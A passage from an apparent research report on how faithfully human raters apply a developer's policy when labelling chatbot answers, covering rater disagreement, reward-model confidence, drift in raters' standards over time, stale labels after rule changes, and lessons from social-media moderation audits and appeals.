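Filtering may improve training data even if it makes the agreement figure misleading. Reward models trained on Nvidia's filtered data scored about 10 percentage points higher than earlier ones on two standard tests, though the data also differed from older datasets in many other ways. Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering labels generally made their reward models less accurate, and that leaving out the raters who agreed least with others didn't help.

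Language models agree with each other even more than people do. Jin and colleagues also had six models label their 300 pairs, and any two models agreed on 89.6% to 96.0% of them. Agreement between a student and a model ranged from 74.3% to 90.3%, which the researchers took as evidence that the models' labels reliably reflect human preferences. The models may be more consistent than the students, but they also learned from much of the same kind of text and could share the same biases, which would produce high agreement too.

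### Why raters disagree

Developers used to publish only one label per pair, which hid most disagreements. Zhang and colleagues obtained and released the individual labels for MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs, four raters each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters each). They counted a pair as *diverging* if raters disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out cases where everyone's preference was slight. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2, 24% did.

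The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted them by likely cause. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| What raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| The meaning of an unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
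| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| How technical an answer should be | 10% | 10% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Whether to answer or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

These shares are rough, because deciding why two raters disagree is a matter of judgement. When three of the researchers independently classified 50 more pairs from each dataset, kappa for choosing exactly the same set of causes was just under 0.6.

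Length was the most common cause in both datasets. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer discusses a list of factors in 356 words, while the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Raters as a group often prefer longer answers, but individual raters differ a good deal in how much detail they want.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from personal taste rather than careless labelling. They object to treating such differences as noise, and the differences are legitimate if a developer wants to record a range of opinion. If the developer has its own policy, though, the disagreements are a sign of gaps in its instructions. A rule that casual questions should get short answers would settle the necklace example, and raters could apply it whatever their taste.

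A rule would help less with mistakes in an answer. Some raters miss them, and others notice them but consider them minor. Better instructions can specify how much a mistake should count, but they can't help a rater who lacks the knowledge to notice it.

Raters may also disagree because the form requires them to choose between different faults. Ziegler and colleagues found that even they had trouble labelling consistently when one summary was inaccurate and another left out something important. They suggested asking raters to describe a problem instead. Raters who disagree about which fault is worse may still agree that both are faults.

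### What reward models do with contested pairs

A reward model that can detect which pairs of answers divide people should give both answers in those pairs similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Bradley–Terry reward models on the majority's verdicts and running them on new pairs. On MultiPref, the reward model was at least as confident about pairs that had split the raters. The average probability it gave to the answer it scored higher was 0.79 on pairs where nobody had rejected the majority's choice, 0.80 on diverging pairs, and 0.82 on pairs where raters had strong preferences in opposite directions.

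The equivalent figures for HelpSteer2 were 0.75, 0.72 and 0.73, so confidence fell only slightly on contested pairs. A chatbot trained against these scores is rewarded about as much for taking one side of a dispute as for giving an answer everyone prefers.

Training reward models on every rater's label instead of the majority verdict made them less confident in general, but they learned little about where people disagree. For MultiPref, the model's probability fell to 0.67 on pairs where raters agreed and 0.66 on pairs where they diverged.

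A single score for each answer also can't show when raters are split. Equal scores could mean that everyone finds two answers equally good, or that half the raters strongly prefer one and half the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried a reward model that predicts both an average score and how widely scores vary. They measured how well each model could tell pairs that raters strongly disagreed on from pairs they agreed on, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ordinary Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. The new model scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and predicted raters' choices just as well. The improvement is modest, but a developer could use such a model to find pairs that need a ruling from the people who wrote the policy.

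The researchers found a similar problem with an AI grader that was allowed to declare ties. It named a winner on 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs where raters diverged and 73.1% of those where they agreed. When raters disagreed about whether to answer or refuse a request, the grader chose the answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. If a developer's policy is to refuse in doubtful cases, a grader like this would mark the chatbot down for following it.

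### The limits that agreement sets

Under a single policy, two raters who choose different answers can't both be right. If they agree on a share A of two-way choices, one of them is wrong on each of the rest, so their average fidelity can be no higher than (1 + A)/2, however their errors arise. The maximum is 86.5% at 73% agreement and 80% at 60% agreement.

In MultiPref, the four labels diverge on 39% of pairs. If a developer had a definite verdict on every pair, at least one label on each diverging pair would be wrong, so at least about 10% of all the labels would be wrong.

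Low agreement between raters rules out high average fidelity to a single policy, but high agreement doesn't establish it, because raters can agree on the wrong label. If they are wrong on every pair they agree about, their average fidelity is (1 − A)/2, where A is the agreement rate, or 13.5% at 73% agreement. The range of possible fidelity widens as agreement rises. At 90% agreement, average fidelity could be anywhere from 5% to 95%, and at 100% it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

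A developer has to compare its raters' labels with the verdicts of the people who set the policy to find out where in that range the raters fall. One researcher's quick label is a poor substitute. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. When a rater and a researcher disagree, the researcher may be the one who would change their mind after discussing it. Discussion can produce agreement through deference as well as better judgement, but the people responsible for a policy are entitled to decide together what it means.

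## Do raters' standards drift as the work goes on?

A developer can measure how faithful its raters are in a given week by comparing their labels with the policy writers' verdicts. If agreement is lower three months later, the cause may be rater drift, a change in the standard raters apply while their instructions stay the same. But agreement can also fall because the developer has rewritten the instructions, hired different raters or given them harder pairs to compare.

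### Four changes that look alike

Suppose raters flag 10% of a chatbot's answers for invented personal experience in January and 6% in June. At least four things could explain the drop, and the totals alone aren't enough to tell which.

| What changed | Why flags might fall | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' standards | Raters who used to flag "I always find" now let it pass | Give the same raters January's answers again, with January's instructions |
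| The instructions | A revised guide allows "I always find" | Compare labels from just before and just after the revision |
| The workforce | Strict raters left and lenient ones replaced them | Look only at raters who worked in both months |
| The answers | The model claims experience less often | Mix some of January's answers into June's work |

Raters' average accuracy can change as people join or leave, even if no individual judges differently. Suppose 80 raters are right on 85% of pairs and another 20 are right on 75%, for an average of 83%. If the developer dismisses the weaker group, the average rises to 85%. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes how OpenAI researchers dismissed their weakest raters, so part of any improvement over time would have come from those dismissals.

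Raters can seem to get worse as a model improves, even if their standards stay the same, because more of the answers are good and the choice between them is harder. On that project, researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, so agreement on an even mix would be about 72.5%. If nine comparisons in ten were hard, it would be about 66.5%, six points lower.

### When bad answers become rare

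The best experimental evidence that standards can shift unintentionally comes from psychology. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. The colours ran from very purple to very blue, and half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end. For some students, that share then fell in steps to 6%. As blue dots became rare, these students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The share stayed at half for the other students, and their judgments didn't change.

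The shift still appeared in another study when the researchers told participants that blue dots would become less common. In a study of 91 students, they asked some to judge the same colour the same way each time, and offered some of those a chance at a $10 bonus for being among the five most consistent. Both groups' judgements still shifted. The instruction alone didn't reduce the effect, but with the bonus the estimated effect was about 30% smaller than for students who received neither the instruction nor the bonus. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, participants counted a narrower range of colours as blue.

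The task in the last of the seven studies is the closest to rating chatbot answers. Participants acted as members of an ethics board, read 240 research proposals, and decided whether each study should go ahead. After 96 proposals, unethical ones became rarer for some of the participants. By the end, those participants rejected ambiguous proposals more often than at the start.

Successful training produces similar conditions in a rating project. If the model stops posing as a chef, raters looking for invented experience will find fewer clear cases and may begin to flag harmless phrases such as "I always find that risotto rewards patience". A developer that counted flags would then underestimate its progress. If real violations fell from 10% of answers to 4%, but raters also began flagging harmless phrases in another 3%, the reported rate would be 7%.

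Asking raters to choose between two answers partly protects against drift, because a rater who has become stricter will usually be stricter about both. The protection fails when only one answer is borderline. If one answer about risotto says "I always find" and the other is plainer but slightly less clear, a rater whose idea of invented experience has widened may switch to the plainer one. Project Lily's one-to-seven scores are less protected because raters give each answer its own score.

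The result may not carry over to preference labelling for other reasons too. Each dot appeared for half a second, while a rater may spend minutes on an answer. All the shifts happened over a few hundred judgements, so they are weak evidence about what happens over months. And nobody gave the students a definition of blue. Detailed guidelines made Röttger's annotators much more consistent with each other, and such guidelines might also keep a rater's standard from drifting, but Levari and colleagues didn't test that.

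Feedback can reverse the direction of the shift. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, analysed results from 51 people who did the dot task twice, once with feedback after every answer and once without. In both cases the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. People widened the category of blue without feedback, as before, but narrowed it with feedback.

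The researchers propose that people track different things in the two conditions. Someone without feedback may notice that they keep answering "not blue" and compensate by answering "blue" more often. Someone with feedback can see that a growing share of their mistakes are false alarms, and becomes more cautious. Some of this caution persisted when people who had started with feedback then did the task without it.

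Feedback also made people's judgments more alike, because the experimenters were now deciding what counted as blue. Telling raters whether they got each test case right could likewise help them agree with each other and follow the developer's policy more closely overall, but it could also make them more likely to miss a rare violation. Raters who get no feedback may instead come to flag too much.

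Raters' experience may also affect how their standards shift. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts were more inclined to report a fracture when fractures were common, while novices were more inclined to report one when fractures were rare, though the difference between the groups was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found that people widened their idea of mental illness when clear symptoms became less common, but the effects were small. So a developer can't assume that rarity will shift its raters' standards by much, or know the direction of any shift in advance.

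### Working out what the rule means

People can also change their standard as they learn from the items. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, call this *concept evolution*. Suppose someone is sorting web pages by whether they are about travel. After 50 pages, they see a timetable for commuter trains and decide that it doesn't count. By the same standard, a page about airport parking that they accepted an hour earlier may not count either, but its label doesn't change.

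*Machine Teaching* (2017) explains that ordinary training methods assume labels describe a single fixed concept, so when a person's standards drift, their early and late labels simply look inconsistent. Kulesza and colleagues designed a labelling tool that helps people refine a concept as they go, by grouping similar cases and keeping earlier decisions in view. They ran five experiments, including a controlled laboratory study, and found that people labelled more consistently with such a tool than with ordinary labelling.

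With concept evolution, unlike the shift in Levari's experiments, the later labels may well be better. So a developer that finds a difference between January's labels and June's should look at the cases before taking January's as the standard.

The people in Kulesza's study were developing their own concept. Anthropic's early crowdworkers were in much the same position, because they could decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. A rater who applies someone else's policy has less freedom, but will still work out what a vague rule means by applying it. Raters can also meet a new case as easily when comparing two answers as when judging one.

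The standards of the people who write the policy are probably the most likely to drift, because these people are the freest to change their minds. Before drafting instructions, Stiennon and colleagues compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements with a small group of raters. Policy writers who keep seeing new cases after that may come to disagree with gold labels they set in the first week. A rater can then be marked wrong for giving the verdict the policy writers would now choose.

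Standards may also drift when people mark school essays. A marker who has just read several weak essays may give a 5 to work that would have earned a 4 the week before. Marking essays is more like scoring chatbot answers from one to seven than choosing between them, because a marker who has become more generous can still put two essays in the same order.

Survey researchers watch for a different problem, *panel conditioning*, in which taking part in a survey changes how people answer later rounds. Something similar could happen to raters as they learn how the form works. If choosing "much better" opened a box for a long explanation, for example, some raters might learn to choose "slightly better" to avoid writing one. Asking raters to compare two answers would not prevent this, because they would be responding to the form.

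### What is known about preference raters

No public study appears to have followed the same preference raters for weeks or months while keeping their instructions and a set of test pairs unchanged. The available evidence comes from one project's internal check, a short repeat test and two people labelling a different kind of text.

Stiennon and colleagues worried that their raters' criteria would gradually shift because they were hiring new raters and existing ones were gaining practice. To check for this, they included in most batches some comparisons between a summary from an early model and one written by a person. A change in how often raters preferred one source would suggest that their preferences were shifting. The researchers report that this rate stayed roughly constant, within noise.

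This is reassuring, particularly because it rules out improving answers as an explanation. But the check used the easiest kind of comparison in the project, so raters could have changed how they chose between summaries of similar quality without affecting the result. Changes in raters' standards can also cancel out and leave the rate steady. If raters became more forgiving of mistakes and less forgiving of length, they might choose the human summary as often as before. The researchers were also giving raters regular feedback and dismissing some of them, so the result may show that close supervision prevents drift, and raters who are supervised less closely might still drift.

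*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports how often people repeated their own choices. Participants compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. The same model had written both, one with access to stored information about the participant and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%. They repeated their preference 74% of the time when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

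Some of the other 24 choices may have been changes to a tie rather than reversals, because participants had preferred one answer in every pair the first time and the form also allowed "about the same". Participants were also giving their own opinions instead of applying a policy. Most importantly, the figure measures reliability and doesn't show the direction of the changes. They could be random error, or they could be drift if most of the ten participants had come to like less personal answers.

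*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) studies phrases such as "rather than" in research papers. Two annotators labelled examples, marking some as annoying, and saw 80 of them a second time without being told. The first gave the same label to 61 of the repeats and the second to 67. The second annotator changed two labels to "annoying" and none the other way, which is far too few to establish a trend.

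Yet overall, that annotator called 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so their standard seems to have changed between sessions rather than gradually. The researchers had analysed the first batch before the annotators labelled the second, and considered whether this might have influenced the later labels.

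The annotators saw the examples in random order, so a stricter or more lenient day affected every group of papers about equally. If a developer had its old model's answers rated in one batch and its new model's in the next, a similar shift in strictness between batches would look like a difference between the models.

Drift in raters' standards does the most damage when many raters drift the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful or distressing work could change what raters reward, and that raters working under the same conditions might change in the same direction. Suppose 60% of rested raters prefer the warmer of two answers, and 80% of strained raters do. If a third of the labels come from strained raters, the warmer answer wins about 67% of the time, and its lead in Bradley–Terry score is 0.69, compared with 0.41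 if all the raters were rested. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would make the estimate of that larger lead more precise but wouldn't correct it.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that raters' standards drift as the work goes on and propose a way to test this, but they present no evidence that it has happened. They note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with much less from people who compare answers. The idea would also be hard to test on existing data, because preference datasets often record when a rater made each choice but usually not what the rater had seen earlier, how long they had been working or when they last had a break.

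### When the instructions change

One Project Lily rater complained that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites 404 Media. This is one person's view, and it doesn't show how often or how much the guidelines changed.

Frequent revisions to the rating guide can look like drift. If a different fifth of the raters reads an update each week, the labels will change gradually over five weeks, even though each rater switches rules in a day. During those weeks, raters who disagree may each be following the version they last read. Contradictions within the guide make this worse, because a rater may follow one passage this week and a conflicting one the next without noticing.

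A developer may have good reasons to revise its rules. Mu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that safety data can become outdated as guidelines change to reflect new model capabilities or changes in how people use the models. They describe a developer that periodically retrains its chatbot to follow an updated policy. Priorities can also change within a single project, as they did for InstructGPT between the training labels and the final evaluations.

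Old labels don't change when the policy does. Sycophancy is a simple example. Cox reports that Project Lily's contractors are training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic. Suppose a developer has 9,000 labels on pairs of answers that differ mainly in whether they flatter the user. Its instructions didn't mention flattery, and raters chose the flattering answer 70% of the time. The developer then adds a rule against flattery and collects 1,000 new labels, 90% of which favour the plain answer.

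Of the 10,000 labels, 6,400 favour flattery. If the developer trains a reward model on all of them, the flattering answer still scores about 0.58 higher than the plain one under the Bradley–Terry formula. With the new labels alone, it would score about 2.2 lower. The developer would need 4,500 new labels in total to bring the two answers level, and more to put the plain one ahead. The reward model receives only the prompt and the answers, so it can't separate labels made under different versions of the rules.

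Each time Stiennon and colleagues built a new reward model, they trained it on all the labels they had collected, which makes sense while the policy stays the same. After the policy changes, a developer could discard the 9,000 old labels, but it would also lose what they record about accuracy and clarity. Relabelling only the pairs that the new rule affects would preserve the rest, if the developer could find those pairs. A developer that knows when each rater made a choice, and when that rater received each version of the instructions, can at least work out which rule the rater was supposed to be following.

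Old labels can therefore become less faithful to the developer's policy even if no one made a mistake. The raters who preferred flattery may have matched the policy perfectly at the time, but the developer would reject most of their labels if it judged the same pairs today.

### How large a fall is evidence of drift?

Gold items help to separate these causes because a developer can keep them the same while everything else changes. Suppose raters match the policy's authors on 84% of 200 gold items in one week, and on 78% of 200 in a later week. To judge whether chance could explain the fall, the developer can divide it by its standard error, which is the typical size of the differences that chance alone would produce:

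z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

p₁ and p₂ are the two scores, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of items, and p is the combined score for both weeks, 81%. The standard error is about 3.9 percentage points, so z is about 1.5. If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large would still appear about one time in eight. With 1,000 items in each week, the standard error would be about 1.8 points and z about 3.4, and a difference that large would appear by chance less than once in a thousand times.

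The formula treats the two weeks as independent samples. If raters judge the same 200 items both times, the developer can count how many verdicts changed in each direction. A fall from 84% to 78% is a net loss of 12 items. If 16 verdicts went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right, z is 12/√20, or about 2.7, which is fairly strong evidence of a change. If 38 went from right to wrong and 26 from wrong to right, z is only 12/√64, or 1.5. Then 32% of the verdicts changed, the same share as in the three-day test. Repeating items therefore helps most when raters otherwise judge consistently, and only if they don't remember their earlier answers.

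A single rater may take a long time to judge enough gold items. One who compares 200 pairs a week, a tenth of them gold items, needs ten weeks to judge 200 gold items. Fifty such raters judge 1,000 in a week, so a developer can detect a change they all share much sooner than a change in one person. The formula will somewhat overstate the evidence, though, because verdicts from the same rater or on the same item aren't fully independent. If a developer tested 1,000 perfectly steady raters separately at the usual threshold of about 2, about 25 of them would appear to have declined by chance.

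A rule change can also lower the score even if raters judge exactly as before. Suppose a new rule reverses the correct verdict on 5% of the gold items, and the developer updates the gold labels but the raters don't adjust. If they were right on 84% of those items under the old rule, they are now right on only 16%. Their expected overall score falls 3.4 points, from 84% to 0.95 × 84% + 0.05 × 16%, or 80.6%. With 1,000 items in each week, z would be about 2, just enough to count as significant by the usual standard.

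If the developer forgets to update the gold labels, raters who learn the new rule and apply it as well as they applied the old one will see their scores against those labels drop to 80.6%, while those who ignore it stay at 84%.

The choice of gold items can also hide drift. In several of Levari's studies, people's judgments shifted for dots in the middle of the colour range but not for the clearest ones. Suppose one gold item in ten is borderline, and raters who used to get all of those right now get half of them wrong. The overall score falls by only five points, which could easily be chance on 200 items. Scoring the borderline items separately would show a fall from 100% to 50%.

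## What does content moderation show about applying a written policy at scale?

There is little public data on how often the people who rate AI outputs agree with the people who set the policy. Social media companies face the same problem on a larger scale and publish more about it, partly because the European Union's Digital Services Act requires them to. Meta, for example, writes the rules for what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, and a large workforce, including staff at outside companies, applies them.

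Around 40,000 people work on safety and security for Meta, according to its *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). TikTok had 3,738 moderators covering the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024 (Drecksler, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, 2026). These people mostly apply company policy rather than law. Platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The rules also change, and Meta reviews its list of banned accounts partly to check that it isn't still enforcing policies it has dropped.

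Moderation also has something like a reward model. When Facebook's reviewers find a violation, they record which rule the post broke, and Meta trains software on those decisions. In the first half of 2025, software made about 81% of Facebook's 23.8 million post removals in the EU, not counting adverts and items for sale.

### How an audit works

Meta checks its removals by having people relabel a sample of the removed posts as violating or not. It uses these labels to estimate *precision*, the share of removals that were correct (Meta, *Precision*, 2025). Two people may judge the same post, and a third breaks the tie if they disagree.

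A tiebreaker's verdict may differ from that of the people who wrote the rule. Suppose a rule bans threats, and a platform removes a post in which someone tells a friend, "I'll kill you if you're late again." Two auditors call it a threat and one calls it a joke, so the removal counts as correct. The policy team might agree that it was a joke. A company can send disputed posts to that team, but the team will never see the posts on which auditors agree, so for most of the sample, accuracy means agreement with the auditors.

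The auditor's own mistakes therefore affect the score. If p is the true share of correct removals, and an auditor judges any post correctly with probability a, then:

measured precision = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a)

If reviewers are right about 95% of removals and auditors judge 95% of those removals correctly, the audit will put the reviewers' precision at 90.5%. Half of the apparent reviewer errors are auditor mistakes. Using the majority vote of three auditors would raise measured precision to 94.3%, close to the true 95%, provided the auditors' mistakes were independent.

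Mistakes that reviewers and auditors share inflate the precision score. Suppose ten of every 100 removals are wrong, six of them because the training material misstates a rule. Auditors who learned from the same material will approve those six. If they make no other mistakes, they will report a precision of 96% when the true figure is 90%.

Meta also has people label samples to estimate *prevalence*, the share of content views that go to posts breaking a rule. In late 2025 the estimated prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to changes in reviewers' training and workflow, which altered how they labelled the samples. A developer looking for rater drift would have to keep its auditors' standards steady too.

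An overall score can also hide frequent errors on an important rule that rarely applies. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) notes that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of posts a quarter for spam but fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. Suppose Facebook removed 300 million posts for spam with 95% precision and 10 million for incitement with 70% precision. Overall precision would be 94%, even though three in ten incitement removals were wrong. Meta therefore measures precision separately for each type of harm when it estimates the number of wrongful removals. The same problem could arise in preference data, where safety labels may be a tiny share of the total, as they were in OpenAI's refusal experiment.

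### What the companies report

Meta announced steps to allow more speech in January 2025, and later that year it first published its precision, the share of its removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives precision of more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. Meta also reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all posted content. This last figure sounds far better because it expresses the same mistakes as a share of all posts, including the 99% or more that Meta never removed.

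Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives the newest figures, about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram. According to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, 87% of them by automated detection, and reinstated 8.4 million.

| What was counted | Result | Out of | Who decided |
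|---|---|---|---|
| Correct removals, Facebook worldwide, first half of 2026 (Meta) | About 91% | Removals, estimated from samples | People and software |
| Reversals, Facebook and Instagram, first half of 2025 (Meta) | 4.1% | Automated actions | Software |
| Posts restored after a complaint, Facebook in the EU, first half of 2025 (Meta) | 3.3% | Removals | People and software |
| The same restored posts (Meta) | 35% | Complaints about removals | People and software |
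| Videos reinstated, TikTok worldwide, last quarter of 2025 (Business Cafe) | 4.8% | Removals | People and software |
| Reversals by platforms in the EU over two years (European Commission) | 30% | 165 million decisions that users appealed | People and software |
| Reversals by out-of-court bodies in the EU, first half of 2025 (European Commission) | 52% | Closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | People and software |

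Even one company's numbers can be hard to compare over time. TikTok (2025) counted about 27.8 million removals in the EU in the first half of 2025. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million as platform details 112 million content* gives 112 million for the second half. A fourfold rise in six months suggests that TikTok changed what it counts.

TikTok claimed 99.1% accuracy for its automated moderation in the second half of 2024, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*. Meta's 4.1% reversal rate also covers only automated decisions. For ordinary Facebook posts, Meta's reversal rate by language ranges from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with English at 10.7%. Every language is above the combined 4.1%, which also covers Instagram and apparently a wider range of automated actions.

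The table has no figures for human decisions alone, which would be a better comparison for raters. The closest available figures are for Facebook's handling of reports that a post is illegal, because people review all of them. Reviewers check each post against Facebook's rules first, and then against the law. In the first half of 2025, users in the EU sent about 654,000 such reports, and about 527,000 led to no removal or restriction. Facebook received 6,296 complaints from people who had reported posts on legal grounds, and it then removed the content in 43% of those cases. That is a high reversal rate for human decisions, but it covers only the reports that someone chose to pursue, about 1% of the unsuccessful ones.

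People made about 85% of Facebook's removals for bullying, and 17% of complaints about bullying removals succeeded. Software made 94% of removals for nudity, and 55% of complaints about those succeeded. The gap may reflect the type of violation as well as whether people or software made the decision. A person can quickly see that software has mistaken a statue for a nude, while a second reviewer may find an insult just as arguable as the first one did.

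### Why appeals don't give the error rate

For every 1,000 posts that Facebook removed in the EU, it received about 95 complaints and restored 33 posts. Some complaints concerned earlier removals, but ignore that for simplicity, and suppose Facebook decides every complaint correctly. The same totals fit very different error rates:

| Wrongful removals per 1,000 | Complaints about wrongful removals | Complaints about correct removals |
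|---|---|---|
| 40 | 33, or 83% of those affected | 62, or 6% of those affected |
| 100 | 33, or 33% of those affected | 62, or 7% of those affected |
| 300 | 33, or 11% of those affected | 62, or 9% of those affected |

In each row, 35% of complaints succeed. The true error rate could be 4%, 10% or 30%, depending on how readily people with a good case complain. Some people don't notice that a post has been removed, and others don't think complaining is worth the trouble. The complaints system may also discourage people. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports the Commission's provisional view that Meta's mechanisms for challenging moderation decisions don't comply with the law.

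A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong. Appeals Centre Europe, an out-of-court body, overturned the platforms in more than three quarters of its early decisions, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. That total includes cases in which the platform hadn't sent the disputed content. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) explains that the Centre may rule for the user if nothing arrives within 30 days, so such a ruling reflects the platform's failure to reply. Meta calls its automation reversal rate only an approximate guide, since "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored".

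Posts that moderators wrongly leave up are even harder to count. They show up in the figures only if someone reports the post and then challenges the decision to keep it. In the first half of 2025, Facebook received about 1.94 million challenges of this kind over ordinary posts in the EU and removed the post in about 10% of them. A threat in a private group may never be counted if all the members approve of it.

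Precision doesn't count these posts either, and it can even improve as a company misses more of them. Suppose 1,000 posts break the rules, and moderators remove 600 of them along with 60 harmless posts. Precision is 91%. If they later remove only the 300 most obvious violations and ten harmless posts, precision rises to 97%, while violations left up rise from 400 to 700. Social Media Today raised this objection when Meta reported fewer mistakes, pointing to a 20% fall in Meta's proactive action against bullying. Meta's answer is that prevalence stayed level for most types of violation. Prevalence is the right kind of measure for this because it is estimated from a sample of what people see rather than from complaints, but it still depends on the labellers' standards.

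### When the rule is popular but its application isn't

Audits and appeals compare one official decision with another, but a study of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView compared moderators' decisions with the views of the people subject to them. People post on the forum to invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Volunteer moderators write and enforce its rules, including bans on rudeness and on accusing others of bad faith. Rule 1 requires direct replies to a post to challenge some part of the poster's view or ask a clarifying question.

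Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, collected about 441,000 comments over three months in 2021, along with the moderators' private records. They surveyed 798 users about 1,876 comments, nearly all of which someone had reported for breaking a rule. Each participant saw five comments and said what they would do as a moderator and what they thought the real moderators would do. Participants then rated their support for the rules and reviewed the comments again with the rules in front of them.

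Users' average support was above 4 out of 5 for four of the five rules and 3.5 for the ban on accusations of bad faith. But the estimated correlation between users' opinions on a comment and what moderators did with it was only 0.15 to 0.45, depending on the rule, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Users' predictions of the moderators' decisions matched those decisions hardly better than their own opinions did. They expected moderators to remove 39% of the comments reported under Rule 1, but moderators had removed 80%. Rule 1 had the lowest correlation, even though it was among the most popular rules and among the ones users recognised most easily.

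Showing people the rules brought the share of comments they would count as violations closer to the moderators' removal rate. It did little to help them pick out the comments the moderators had removed, and the improvement in correlation wasn't statistically significant. This fits Röttger's finding that a short definition barely changes how people label. The rules participants saw were each a few sentences long, and the moderators also keep a longer guide to applying them.

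Moderators can be faithful to their own policy even when their agreement with users is low. One moderator told the researchers that the forum had adopted its rule against accusations of bad faith because so many users didn't find them rude. In Coyne's terms, the moderators wanted users to follow their judgement on this question, and a vote among users would have given the wrong answer.

A smaller test came closer to measuring fidelity. Four of the forum's 19 moderators judged 134 old comments, with two moderators on each. They disagreed with each other on roughly 15% of the comments and with the original decisions on about 26%. Users disagreed with the original decisions on about 30% of the same comments, only slightly more often than the moderators did. Koshy and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they deliberately included awkward cases, such as comments that users had reported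 but moderators had left up. Still, if the original decisions had been as consistent as the survey answers, the moderators should have disagreed with them about as often as they disagreed with each other. Moderators may judge less consistently in their daily work, or they may see context that a survey leaves out.

An older figure, from the technology forum Slashdot, looks much better. When asked to review each other's decisions, moderators there called 92% of the decisions fair. But a reviewer can call a decision fair even if they would have decided differently. A developer should therefore expect a higher score if it shows auditors the rater's choice and asks whether it is reasonable than if it asks them to judge the pair independently.

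### Where the comparison breaks down

Moderators leave more evidence of their reasons than raters do. Facebook's reviewers record which rule a post broke, so auditors can find that one badly worded rule caused many of the mistakes. A label on the risotto answers usually records only which one the rater preferred.

Someone whose post is removed has a reason to object, and Facebook can restore the post. When a rater wrongly prefers an answer with a US hotline number, the person harmed may be a user in Lagos months later, who can't appeal the label because they don't know it exists. By then the label has influenced the reward model's scores, and deleting it from the dataset has no effect until the developer retrains both the reward model and the chatbot.

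The tasks also differ. Moderation rules mostly forbid things, and a moderator decides whether one post breaks them. A chatbot's policy also covers desired qualities such as warmth and brevity, which the rater has to weigh against each other in two answers that may both be acceptable. That probably makes the rater's job harder. Meta's 91% is therefore a poor predictor of how faithfully raters will follow a policy, especially since software makes so many of the decisions it covers.

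Preference labels are easier to audit than moderation decisions in one respect. A sample of removed posts can't include the violations that moderators missed, but every pair in a preference dataset has a label, so a random sample will contain mistakes in both directions.

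## How do users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down differ from paid raters' labels?

Users choose which chatbot answers to give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and they leave nearly all of them unrated. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about one message in 1,000. A paid rater, by contrast, judges whatever the developer sends, apart from tasks the project allows raters to skip.

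Users haven't read the policy either, so in Coyne's terms their clicks may be evidence of what people want, but they aren't an extension of the designers' judgement.

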